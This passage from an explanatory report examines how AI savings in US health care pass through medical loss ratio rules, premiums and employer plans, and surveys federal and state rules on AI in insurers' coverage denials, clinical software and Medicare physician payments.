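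Regulators average the ratio over three years, so refunds for 2026 depend on insurers' results from 2023 to 2025. KFF estimates that insurers will refund $759 million in 2026, less than half the $1.6 billion they refunded in 2025. The average refund in 2025 was $233 per person in individual plans, $190 in small-employer plans and $91 in large-employer plans. An employer may share its refund with workers or put it towards next year's premium.

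### What the rule does with an AI saving

A large-employer plan with a $100 premium might spend $85 on claims and $12 on administration, leaving the insurer a $3 margin. These figures are illustrative and leave out taxes and spending on quality improvement.

| | Claims | Administration | Margin before refund | Ratio | Refund owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $85 | $12.00 | $3.00 | 85% | $0 |
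| AI cuts administration by 40% | $85 | $7.20 | $7.80 | 85% | $0 |
| AI cuts claims by $5 instead | $80 | $12.00 | $8.00 | 80% | $5 |

If AI cuts administrative costs by 40%, as Boston Consulting Group forecasts, the insurer saves $4.80. Claims and the premium haven't changed, so the ratio stays at 85%. The rule therefore requires no refund, and the insurer may keep the whole $4.80.

If AI cuts claims by $5 instead, the ratio falls to 80% and the insurer owes the full $5 to its customers. Three-year averaging phases in this rebate. An insurer with a ratio of exactly 85% in the two previous years would average 83.3% and owe only $1.67 for the first year. If claims and the premium then stayed the same, it would owe $3.33 for the second year and $5 for the third.

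Most insurers are further from the minimum than the one in the example. In 2025, claims alone averaged 87% of premiums in small-employer plans, 91% in large-employer plans and 93% in individual plans, according to KFF. An insurer at the large-employer average could cut its claims by $6 per $100 of premium before the rule required any refund. The rule therefore requires an insurer to return savings on claims only when its ratio is already close to the minimum, and it never requires an insurer to return savings on administration.

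### What happens to the next year's premium

Suppose hospitals and doctors also use AI, and fuller coding raises the insurer's claims by 2%, from $85 to $86.70. The insurer adds the extra $1.70 to the next year's premium. The premium then falls only if the insurer passes on more than $1.70 of its $4.80 administrative saving.

| Share of the administrative saving passed on | Claims | Administration | Margin | Next year's premium | Change |
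|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $86.70 | $7.20 | $7.80 | $101.70 | +1.7% |
| Half | $86.70 | $7.20 | $5.40 | $99.30 | –0.7% |
| All | $86.70 | $7.20 | $3.00 | $96.90 | –3.1% |

The insurer must pass on about 35% of its saving ($1.70 of $4.80) just to keep the premium at $100. All three premiums satisfy the rule, including the highest, whose ratio is 85.3%.

The 2% is an assumption, and probably a high one. The Blue Cross study's estimate of coding growth in hospital stays works out at about $100 per family, or roughly 0.4% of the care the average premium pays for. At 0.4%, the insurer would need to pass on only about 7% of its saving to keep the premium unchanged. But the study did not cover office visits or outpatient treatment, where coding has also increased. The 40% forecast is just as uncertain.

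Claims also rise for reasons largely unrelated to AI. PwC forecasts that the cost of care in employer plans will grow 9% in 2027, a figure that already includes more intensive coding. In the example, 9% growth in claims would raise the premium to $107.65 without the AI saving, or to $102.85 if the insurer passed on all of it. Another year of 9% growth would raise the lower premium by about 8%, because a one-time cut in administrative costs does not slow the growth in claims.

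### Can an insurer count AI as quality improvement?

An insurer near the minimum has a reason to classify AI spending as quality improvement. In the example where claims fall to $80, suppose $2 of the insurer's $12 in administrative spending goes on AI. If that $2 counts as quality improvement, the ratio is 82% instead of 80%, and the refund falls from $5 to $3.

The regulations do not mention AI, so whether software qualifies depends on what it does. Under eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, an activity must aim to improve health in ways the insurer can measure objectively, and it must rest on medical evidence or recognised standards. Managing chronic disease, planning a patient's discharge to avoid a readmission and checking prescriptions for dangerous interactions can all qualify, along with the information technology that supports them. A program that identifies members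 with heart failure who need a nurse's call would therefore probably qualify.

The regulations exclude activities designed mainly to control costs, including claims-processing systems, fraud prevention and reviews of care during or after treatment. Most of the AI tools meant to cut an insurer's costs fall into those groups. Prior authorization is harder to classify, because reviews before treatment may count to the extent that they improve quality. Another section, eCFR's *Expenditures related to Health Information Technology and meaningful use requirements*, allows spending on patient portals and on systems that help doctors, insurers and patients exchange clinical information.

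Many AI products would do both kinds of work. If the same system answers members' questions about their medicines and about unpaid bills, the insurer has to decide how to divide its price between the two. Counting too much of the price as spending on members' health would reduce refunds without making anyone healthier, so regulators would need to see how the insurer uses the system as well as what it paid.

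### Does the rule encourage higher spending?

The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) describes two opposing views of the medical loss ratio rule. One is that it holds premiums down because insurers have to keep administrative costs in line with claims. The other is that it raises costs because an insurer at the limit can increase its profit only by paying more in claims and charging higher premiums.

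The second view follows from the arithmetic. If an insurer must spend at least 85% of premiums on claims and has $85 of claims, it can charge up to $100 without owing a refund, leaving $15 for administration and profit. If AI permanently lowers claims to $80, the limit falls to $94.12, leaving $14.12. If coding raises claims to $86.70, the limit rises to $102, leaving $15.30. So an insurer at the limit has a reason to cut its own paperwork but less reason to challenge hospitals' bills.

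Some evidence suggests that insurers respond to this incentive. In *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2017) used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. Insurers below the minimum could comply by lowering premiums or by paying more in claims. Claims costs rose by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, almost exactly enough to reach the minimum, and premiums did not change. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase probably lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs, so customers may still have gained something.

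If insurers behaved the same way today, one whose claims fell because of AI might accept higher hospital prices or offer more generous coverage instead of cutting premiums. But the incentive to do this is weaker now that the average insurer is well above the minimum. FREOPP, a free-market think tank, points out that it is also weaker where several insurers compete on price, because an insurer that lets its costs rise will lose customers.

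Insurers that own clinics have another way to keep a saving. In a scenario from Fierce Healthcare's *Experts say vertically integrated insurers, providers may be able to skirt medical*, a clinic charges other insurers $300 for a service but charges its parent company $500. The extra $200 counts as a medical claim even though it stays within the company. If the clinic used AI to cut the cost of the service by $50 and its parent still paid $500, the company would keep the $50 and the insurer's medical loss ratio would not change. The drug industry's trade group paid for Milliman's *Medical loss ratio requirements* (2026), which studies this problem. Drugmakers benefit when insurers take the blame for high costs, but the problem is real wherever an insurer sets the price it pays itself.

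The federal government has considered loosening the rule. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026) asked whether the agency should be able to adjust the minimum for individual insurance even in states that had not requested a change. State regulators, through the NAIC, strongly opposed imposing a lower minimum on those states. The minimum was still 80% in July 2026, when KFF published its refund estimates.

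One argument for a lower minimum is that insurers with low claims still have to pay for staff and computers, and those costs take up a larger share of a small premium. AI that cuts those costs would weaken that argument. The actuaries also note that claims have grown faster than administrative costs since the rule began, which makes the minimum easier to meet and could give states room to raise it. A higher minimum would force insurers to return some administrative savings. In the example, an insurer with $85 of claims could charge at most $94.44 if the state required 90%.

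### Competition and rate review

Competition can lower premiums even when the ratio does not. If one insurer keeps its $4.80 and charges $100, a rival with the same costs can charge $97 and take its customers. This works best when people can compare similar plans and several insurers want their business.

The number of insurers in the individual market is falling in some places. Pogue and Knapp count at least six that have announced they will leave the Affordable Care Act's Marketplaces in 2027, so about 650,000 people will have to choose new plans. The head of Providence Health, one of the insurers leaving, said larger insurers had gained the size and resources to operate more efficiently. AI could widen that advantage if the systems are too expensive for small insurers, or narrow it if vendors sell them cheaply.

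Lower premiums in this market would also help taxpayers more than many customers. People who qualify for federal tax credits pay an amount based largely on their income and the cost of a benchmark plan. KFF Health News' *Affordable Care Act Insurers Want More Premium Increases as Enrollment Sags* explains that the government pays more when premiums rise. When premiums fall, then, the government saves first. People who earn just over the limit for credits, about $62,600 a year for a single person, pay the whole premium and would gain the most from a cut.

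State rate review lets regulators look for savings before premiums take effect. Insurers selling individual coverage file their proposed rates with a memorandum explaining what they expect to spend, and an actuary must certify that the rates are neither excessive nor too low. A regulator who knew that an insurer had automated its claims department could ask why its forecast of administrative costs per member had not fallen. Washington's insurance commissioner, Patty Kuderer, promised to review "every assumption" behind the 22.4% average increase that insurers there requested for 2027.

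Rate review has limits, though. A regulator can reject an inflated forecast but generally has to accept the prices in an insurer's contracts with hospitals, and rates that are too low could leave the insurer unable to pay claims. Review did not visibly hold down the typical increase in 2026, when the median proposed increase was 18% and the median final increase was 20% (McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues, 2026, *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027*). Individual insurers may still have had to lower their requests.

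### Employers that pay the bills themselves

The medical loss ratio rule does not apply to self-funded plans, which cover most people with insurance through work. Employers that fund these plans save immediately when claims cost less, but they also immediately pay more when AI helps a hospital code a stay as more complex.

Employers have to bargain for a share of the insurer's administrative savings. If administration costs $285 per person a year, the median the Brown University researchers found, a 40% cut would save $114 per person, or $1.14 million for an employer covering 10,000 people. The insurer keeps that money until the employer negotiates a lower fee or switches to a cheaper administrator. A large employer can invite bids when its contract ends, but a smaller one has less bargaining power and may not know what the insurer's work costs.

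Employers have not always pushed hard for lower costs. AEI argues that they and their workers care more about a wide choice of doctors and hospitals, and that the federal tax break for employer coverage, which grows with the cost of the plan, reduces the pressure to economise. It proposes that employers use AI to search published hospital prices and give workers a share of the saving when they choose a cheaper hospital. Hospitals would have more reason to lower prices if high prices lost them patients, but the approach would do little in towns with only one hospital.

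A cheaper plan does not necessarily reduce the deduction from a worker's wages either. The employer sets the worker's contribution, which rose faster than premiums in 2026, and can instead use its saving to raise pay, improve benefits or increase profits.

### AI in premium filings

Insurers blamed drug prices, labour costs, inflation and the expiring tax credits for their 2026 premium increases, according to Peterson-KFF Health System Tracker's *How much and why ACA Marketplace premiums are going up in 2026* (2025). Their reasons for 2027 are much the same. McGough and colleagues found a median proposed increase of 15% among 276 insurers nationwide, with rising healthcare prices as the main cause. Pogue and Knapp reviewed early filings from 40 insurers in seven states and the District of Columbia, which cited higher payments to hospitals and doctors, greater use of care, drug costs and the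 loss of healthier customers. Pogue and Knapp do not mention AI as either a saving or a cost.

That omission is weak evidence that AI has saved nothing. The filings cover one part of the insurance market, and insurers use the written explanations mainly to say why rates are going up. An insurer that had cut its administrative costs by 5% could enter a slightly lower number without explaining it. But a saving large enough to offset much of a 15% increase would be hard to miss.

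AI may be raising some costs. According to KFF Health News, several insurers told regulators that claims were increasingly for more intense and expensive care. The Peterson-KFF researchers who reviewed the filings thought that patients might be sicker, or that hospitals and doctors might be using AI to find billing codes that pay more. It is hard to tell from the insurers' data which explanation is right, particularly when healthier people are also dropping coverage.

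### Insurers' cost forecasts

PwC's forecast for 2027 draws on surveys and interviews with actuaries at 27 US health plans, which cover more than 103 million people through employers and 8 million through the Marketplaces. According to AJMC, nearly 70% of the actuaries ranked AI-enabled documentation among the top three factors raising costs, and about 20% ranked it first. PwC expects a slightly smaller rise of 8.5% in individual plans, and both forecasts match its revised estimates for 2026.

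Despite AI's high ranking, labour and supplies still contribute more to the 9% increase, according to one of the report's authors cited in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026). The actuaries work for insurers, which can use such forecasts to justify higher premiums and resist hospitals' demands. But insurers also see claims data before almost anyone else and lose money if they forecast badly, so the actuaries' view deserves some weight.

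The forecast also captures AI's costs better than its savings. It measures what insurers pay for medical care, so higher hospital bills raise it, but lower claims-processing costs don't affect it. If AI cut every insurer's administrative costs by 40%, the forecast would still be 9%.

Insurers in other countries are more hopeful. Healthcare Today's *AI may not curb the rising cost of employer health plans* (2026) reports on a survey of 306 insurers in 69 markets by the professional services firm Marsh. In the survey, 55% expected AI to reduce the overall cost of their employer health plans within two to three years, for example by cutting administrative work. Others worried that buying and installing the technology would cost more than it saved. More than a third expected AI to find small abnormalities that doctors would otherwise miss, which could lead to more tests and procedures.

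Marsh's forecasts for 2027 do not yet show a slowdown in the growth of medical claims. Marsh expects claims per person in UK employer plans to rise by 9%, up from 8% in 2026, and by 10.1% worldwide outside the United States, up from 10%.

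## What rules govern AI in coverage decisions and patient care?

US insurers may let AI approve care, but in Medicare Advantage and a growing number of states, a clinician must make or review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The state laws do not apply to the self-funded plans that cover most people with insurance through work. Congress has not passed any significant law on AI in healthcare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so federal agencies mostly apply older rules to AI. Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules changed how often insurers deny care or what care costs.

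The rules for coverage decisions depend on who provides the coverage.

| Type of coverage | Main rule on AI and denials | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The insurer must judge the individual patient, and a health professional must review denials | CMS |
| Traditional Medicare | A clinician must review denials in the WISeR test | CMS |
| Medicaid managed care | A person with suitable expertise must decide on denials; no federal rule specific to AI | States and CMS |
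| Individual and fully insured employer plans | State AI law, where there is one | State insurance regulators |
| Self-funded plans of private employers | A "full and fair" review, which regulators have not yet interpreted for AI | Department of Labor, and members through the courts |

### Medicare Advantage

The federal regulations for Medicare Advantage plans, eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, require insurers to consider a member's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. Insurers must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Where those criteria leave gaps, insurers may write their own, but they must publish them with the supporting evidence.

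CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, explains how the regulation applies to AI. If a program predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, the insurer may use the prediction to plan her care, but it may not stop paying on day 17 because of it. It first has to reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If she appeals, the insurer has to prove that its decision was right. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege a practice much like the one the memo prohibits, although they sued before CMS issued the memo.

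The memo also bars insurers from using AI to change their criteria over time. Software may apply only the insurer's published criteria. A model that keeps learning from past decisions could gradually require more evidence to approve a scan, without anyone at the insurer deciding to be stricter.

CMS can audit insurers, fine them, stop them from enrolling new members or end their contracts. An auditor still has to work out from the file whether the reviewer judged the patient's condition or copied the software's prediction.

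CMS proposed further guardrails on AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024 (CMS, 2024). The Trump administration did not finalise these guardrails, which dealt with bias and discrimination, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Gaynor's *CMS Releases CY27 MA, Part D Policy and Technical Changes Proposed Rule* (2025) reports that in November 2025 CMS instead proposed to drop health equity requirements for the committees that oversee Medicare Advantage insurers' authorization policies.

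### Deadlines and published denial rates

A second federal rule, the Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule (CMS-0057-F), sets deadlines and reporting duties for insurers, whether or not they use AI. CMS finalised it in 2024. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on the federal Marketplace, but not most employer plans.

Payers must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, but these deadlines do not apply to Marketplace plans. The deadlines give insurers a reason to automate, because software can clear the simple requests while clinicians work on the rest. They can also lead clinicians to rush if an insurer employs too few clinicians.

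Each year, payers must also publish the share of prior authorization requests they approved and denied. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* analysed the largest insurers' data. These insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in Marketplace plans, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. Healthcare Dive reported higher rates at some companies: UnitedHealth denied 17% in Medicare Advantage, Independence Health Group 23% in Medicaid and Centene 25% in the Marketplaces.

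These figures cannot show whether AI was involved. Insurers do not have to break them down by service or give reasons for denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. The data also leave out prescription drugs. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* found that the data are hard to locate because each insurer can put them in a different place on its website.

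An insurer with stricter approval rules can have a lower overall denial rate, which makes it look more lenient. Suppose Insurer A requires approval only for back surgery and denies 200 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 20%. Insurer B receives the same surgery requests and makes the same decisions, but it also requires approval for 1,000 routine scans and denies 20 of them. Its overall rate is 11%, even though it denied 20 more requests and created twice as much paperwork.

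By 1 January 2027, when the last part of the rule takes effect, payers must run an electronic interface that lets a doctor's software check whether a service needs approval, find out which documents to send and receive the decision. Like approval during the visit, this should help most with simple requests because, as the Peterson Health Technology Institute points out, insurers will still have their own criteria.

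In April 2026, CMS proposed extending many of these requirements to drugs, with electronic authorization starting in October 2027. The proposal would also add small-employer plans sold through the federal Marketplace.

### California's law

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law on AI in coverage decisions. It applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers, and to companies that review requests on their behalf.

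Suppose a doctor requests an MRI for a California patient with back pain. The insurer's software may approve it immediately. If the software finds that the request does not meet the criteria, it may not deny, delay or change the care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software must also use the patient's record, not just data about groups of patients.

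The insurer has to describe its use of AI in its written policies, apply the tool fairly and limit how it uses patients' data. It must also periodically check how well the tool performs and revise it to make it as accurate as possible. The state's two health insurance regulators, the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance, can inspect the tool and penalise violations.

The law covers only judgements about medical necessity. If a plan excludes weight-loss drugs, software can reject a claim for one without a doctor's involvement. Most state laws have the same limit, according to KFF. The limit is reasonable where the contract is clear, since a doctor's opinion would not change what the plan covers. But software can misread a claim and apply an exclusion to the wrong treatment, and these laws do not require anyone to look at the case before the insurer refuses to pay.

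### What other states require

In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas banned insurers from using AI alone to deny a request, according to WEDI (2025), a health data standards group. Arizona's legislature dropped earlier wording about AI. The law it passed requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually and use independent judgement, according to the AMA. Nebraska also requires companies that review requests to disclose their use of AI, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect a reviewer's automated system at any time. Maryland restricts what reviewers may do with patients' data.

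States introduced 45 more bills on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) by Manatt Health, a consultancy that tracks these laws. Few of them passed. The table lists the new laws on coverage decisions and draws on Manatt Health and *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by RISE, an association for health plan professionals.

| State | In force from | What the law requires |
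|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only licensed clinicians may deny care as medically unnecessary; insurers report each year on denials that AI aided |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may carry out the first review but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Minnesota | 25 August 2026 | A human must review denials; insurers tell members and the state that they use AI |
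| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Insurers disclose their use of AI and certify each year that they check for discrimination and errors |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews denials, and insurers audit the accuracy of their AI |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider must approve every denial |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Insurers publish approval and denial statistics and disclose their use of AI to the state, doctors and members |

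Washington's reports could be the most useful to researchers because they should link AI to denials. Georgia's law, by contrast, does not explicitly require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they use AI, according to the National Law Review. A patient who doesn't know that software assessed her request can still appeal, but she has less reason to suspect that no person reviewed it.

Maryland passed a second law in 2026 that may help regulators catch problems without asking insurers about AI. Insurers must report denials to the state insurance commissioner every quarter, and the commissioner can investigate a significant increase, such as denials doubling in the months after an insurer installs new software. Illinois and Indiana also passed laws in 2026 that place restrictions on using AI to lower billing codes.

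### Guidance from insurance regulators

In states without a specific law, insurance regulators can apply general rules on unfair practices and discrimination to AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin in 2023 that explains how. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026, according to KFF.

The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance and every use of AI, from setting prices to paying claims. It tells insurers to write down how they govern AI and to set up controls against harmful outcomes. Regulators may ask how an insurer developed, tested and uses a system, even if an outside company supplied it. Insurers buy much of their review software, and vendors often treat how it works as a trade secret.

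The bulletin creates no new penalties and does not specifically require a doctor to review denials, so its effect depends on how closely regulators examine insurers. To help them, the NAIC has developed an AI evaluation tool, which a group of states began to pilot in 2026. Its questionnaires cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks, which systems could do the most harm and what data they use. An examiner could use the answers to decide which systems to look at closely, but the insurer supplies them.

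The association's consumer representatives, who speak for policyholders at its meetings, want regulators to go further. In late 2024, they reported that laws and regulations lacked safeguards for this use of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* by the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), a legal advocacy group for people on low incomes.

### Employer plans beyond the reach of state law

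The largest gap in the state laws is self-funded employer coverage. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance rules. States still regulate fully insured plans, so InsuranceNewsNet's 2025 report *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* overstates the gap by counting all 156 million people with employer coverage as outside state law. About 110 million people are in self-funded plans, if the 71% of covered workers in those plans have families of average size. Some of them are in government plans that ERISA does not cover.

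In California, SB 1120 could therefore require a company to send a worker's denial to a physician if she is in a state-regulated plan, but the state could not require the same for a worker in a self-funded plan run by that company.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim. The Department of Labor has not explained how this applies when AI is involved, but it has acted against automated denials. In one recent case, it alleged that a large plan administrator had denied claims in bulk without assessing whether each patient needed the care. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate members, according to KFF. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, but the same reasoning could apply to AI-driven denials.

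Individual members have weaker legal remedies. In *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a review of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, Monahan (2026) mainly worries that ERISA overrides state protections and offers little in their place. A member who wins in court can usually recover the benefit the plan owed her, and sometimes her legal costs, but not compensation for harm caused by the delay. If a plan wrongly refuses a $2,000 scan and she sues and wins, it may pay only the $2,000 it already owed. Most people would not sue over that amount, so the plan saves money on nearly every such denial.

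Employers could close part of the gap by requiring human review in their contracts with administrators. Under ERISA, they must already act in members' interests and monitor the companies they hire, although courts have rarely applied this duty to health plans. Some states have set AI rules for their own employees' coverage. Washington's 2026 law includes public employee plans, according to *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS). Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee plans in September 2026, according to *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026).

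### When human review is only a signature

A law that requires only a human decision on each denial may allow a doctor to sign without thinking about the case. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 120 denials and a reviewing doctor's time costs $150 an hour. If the doctor spends 20 minutes on each case, the reviews cost $6,000. If the doctor spends 1.2 seconds on each, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's doctors, they cost $6.

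Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees reliance on human review as a deeper problem than the exemption of self-funded plans from state insurance rules. Most of the state bills he has seen would require a person to sign off on the software's decision, according to InsuranceNewsNet. But people tend to accept a computer's recommendation, particularly when they have many cases to get through and the software has already written the reasons for refusal. Reviewers may also see few of the cases that would teach them to question the software, because it approves the easy requests itself.

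Arizona's requirement for independent judgement is stronger as written, but a regulator cannot directly observe whether a doctor exercised it. The time spent on each file and the share of recommended denials that reviewers reject would be useful evidence, though a low rejection rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers defer to it. To tell these apart, an examiner could insert test cases in which the software recommends the wrong decision and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve 18 of 20 mistaken denials, the review gives patients little protection from the software's errors.

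### AI tools used in patient care

The rules for AI that helps treat patients differ from those for AI that decides what an insurer will cover. The patient-care rules affect costs because they determine which tasks AI may do without a clinician.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless Congress has excluded it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation if it meets four conditions:

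- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the reasons, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms is therefore a medical device. A program that suggests blood pressure drugs to a doctor and explains why may not be a device, but one that tells a patient to change her dose is. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared a product of the latter kind, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medicines within limits set by their clinician. Manatt Health describes it as the first cleared product from a digital health company to use a large language model directly with patients.

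In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that loosened its approach to software that advises doctors. Under earlier guidance, software counted as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Vendors can sell more tools without paying or waiting for FDA review, but hospitals have to do more of the checking.

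Another proposal could make that checking harder. Certified electronic record systems must currently give users a "model card" that explains, for example, how the developer built and tested the AI in the system. A federal health technology office has proposed removing this requirement but had not issued a final rule by July 2026.

FDA rules do not cover the algorithms insurers use to decide on coverage. KFF reports that some critics want the agency to test those algorithms before insurers can use them, as it does with medical devices. This would cover self-funded plans too, because federal law would govern the product itself. But the FDA judges whether products are safe and effective for medical use, and has no experience deciding whether an insurer has applied a contract correctly.

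Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money also have to follow Section 1557, the anti-discrimination part of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces this. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's protections for gender identity but left the duty to check tools in place.

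A tool can discriminate without using any of those inputs. KFF describes an algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs are often lower because they have less access to care. A hospital that checked only whether a tool uses race as an input could miss this problem, although Section 1557's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

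States are also limiting what AI may do in treatment, mostly in mental health. Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 that let licensed therapists use AI for support tasks but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Colorado will also stop insurers from paying for psychotherapy delivered by AI. These rules protect vulnerable people from an unproven treatment, but they rule out the largest labour saving, since a therapist still has to be present for every session. Rules on AI scribes limit savings much less. Louisiana and Rhode Island only require clinicians to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit.

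Utah, by contrast, has suspended some of its rules for companies that test AI under state supervision. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate halt to one of these tests, a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The board argued that licensed practitioners should handle renewals and that the state had not consulted it. State officials refused, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

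### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration argues that a patchwork of state AI laws holds back American companies. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban states from regulating AI for 10 years. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The administration then published a framework asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws while keeping those that protect consumers and prevent fraud, according to KFF.

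An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as NHeLP's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues. Congress has to pass a law, or a court has to strike down the state's law. NHeLP worries that states may still weaken their prior authorization rules for fear of a lawsuit.

Colorado's experience partly supports that fear. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's broad law against discrimination by AI, and the Justice Department joined the case. The court paused enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one that exempts most organisations covered by federal health privacy law. The governor had wanted changes since he signed the original law in 2024, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the replacement. Colorado also passed its separate law on insurers' use of AI in 2026, so the federal challenge did not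 stop the state from regulating coverage decisions.

A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would override, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. It excludes laws on how people and companies use AI, so it would probably leave SB 1120 and similar laws in place. A broader bill could override them, and courts would then have to decide how far Congress meant to intrude on the states' traditional role in regulating insurance. Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI rules by early December 2026.

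### What the rules cost and whether they work

Insurers object mainly to the number of different rules. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* that working through state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. An insurer operating in Alabama, Utah and Washington has to prepare a certification for one state, public statistics for another and a report on AI-aided denials for the third. Those costs are largely fixed, so they burden a small insurer more than a national one. A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow, but if it were weak, patients in states with strong laws would lose protection.

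The argument that human review slows approvals is less convincing, because most of the laws let software approve requests on its own. Many insurers also promised in 2025 that medical professionals would review clinical denials. If they already do, the laws should add little to their costs. In the example above, having a doctor spend 20 minutes on each proposed denial costs $6 per request received, while each round of authorization costs an insurer $40 to $50.

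Careful review would add more to spending by changing decisions than through the cost of the reviews themselves. If the doctor rejected 12 of the software's 120 proposed denials, and each was for a $2,000 scan, the insurer would pay an extra $24,000, four times the cost of the reviews. Premiums would eventually reflect that. But if the 12 patients needed their scans, skipping the review would have saved the $24,000 by withholding care they had already paid for.

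Clinicians and patients' advocates support the laws but doubt that they are enough. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told InsuranceNewsNet that doctors still face delays, inconsistent rules and decisions that insurers do not explain. Fines may not deter large insurers, which can easily afford them. Insurers have also fought some of the bills, including one in Rhode Island to restrict the use of AI in denials, which passed only one chamber of the legislature.

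There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these rules reduced wrongful denials. Most took effect in 2025 or later. The federal denial data begin with 2025, when the Medicare Advantage rule and California's law were already in force, so they include no earlier year for comparison.

Researchers could use the gap in state law to find out, by comparing how denials changed in fully insured and self-funded plans after a law took effect. Many insurers run both kinds of plan in the same state, often with the same staff and software. If denials fell only among fully insured members, the law probably caused the drop. If they fell in both groups, the insurer may have changed its process for everyone, and researchers would need to compare it with insurers in states without such a law. They would also have to read a sample of patients' records, because a fall in denials could mean that insurers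 refused necessary care less often or that they approved more waste.

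## Which payment and disclosure rules would turn AI savings into lower prices?

The most direct way to pass on savings from AI is to pay less for the work that AI makes cheaper. Medicare has begun to cut doctors' fees on the assumption that their work gets faster, but the first cut is small and mostly moves money from some doctors to others. Other changes have been proposed that would adjust payments for fuller coding, pay for patients' health instead of visits, or remove the paperwork that AI now automates. Disclosure rules would help payers see which prices to lower, but they don't lower prices directly.

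### Lower fees for faster work

Medicare pays doctors a set price, called the conversion factor, for each relative value unit (RVU) assigned to a service. If AI halves the time a doctor needs to read a scan, the RVUs for the doctor's work should fall. But CMS reviews only a few services each year, and it has relied on doctors' estimates of their own time, collected in surveys that few of them answer.

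In 2026 CMS introduced an "efficiency adjustment", which cuts the work RVUs of most services by 2.5%. CMS plans to cut them again every three years. The first cut applies to 91% of physician services, including most operations and scans, according to AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025). CMS exempted new services, maternity care, services on its telehealth list, and services it considers time-based, such as office visits and mental health care.

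CMS added up five years of a productivity figure for the whole private economy outside farming, rather than measuring how much faster doctors had become. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* (2025) lists the yearly amounts in the proposed rule as 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%.

The table follows an illustrative procedure worth 4 RVUs in 2025, 2 of them for the doctor's work. It leaves out regional adjustments and other changes to the fee schedule.

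| Year | RVUs | Conversion factor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.00 | $32.35 | $129.39 |
| 2026 | 3.95 | $33.40 | $131.93 |
| 2027 | 3.95 | $32.63 | $128.89 |

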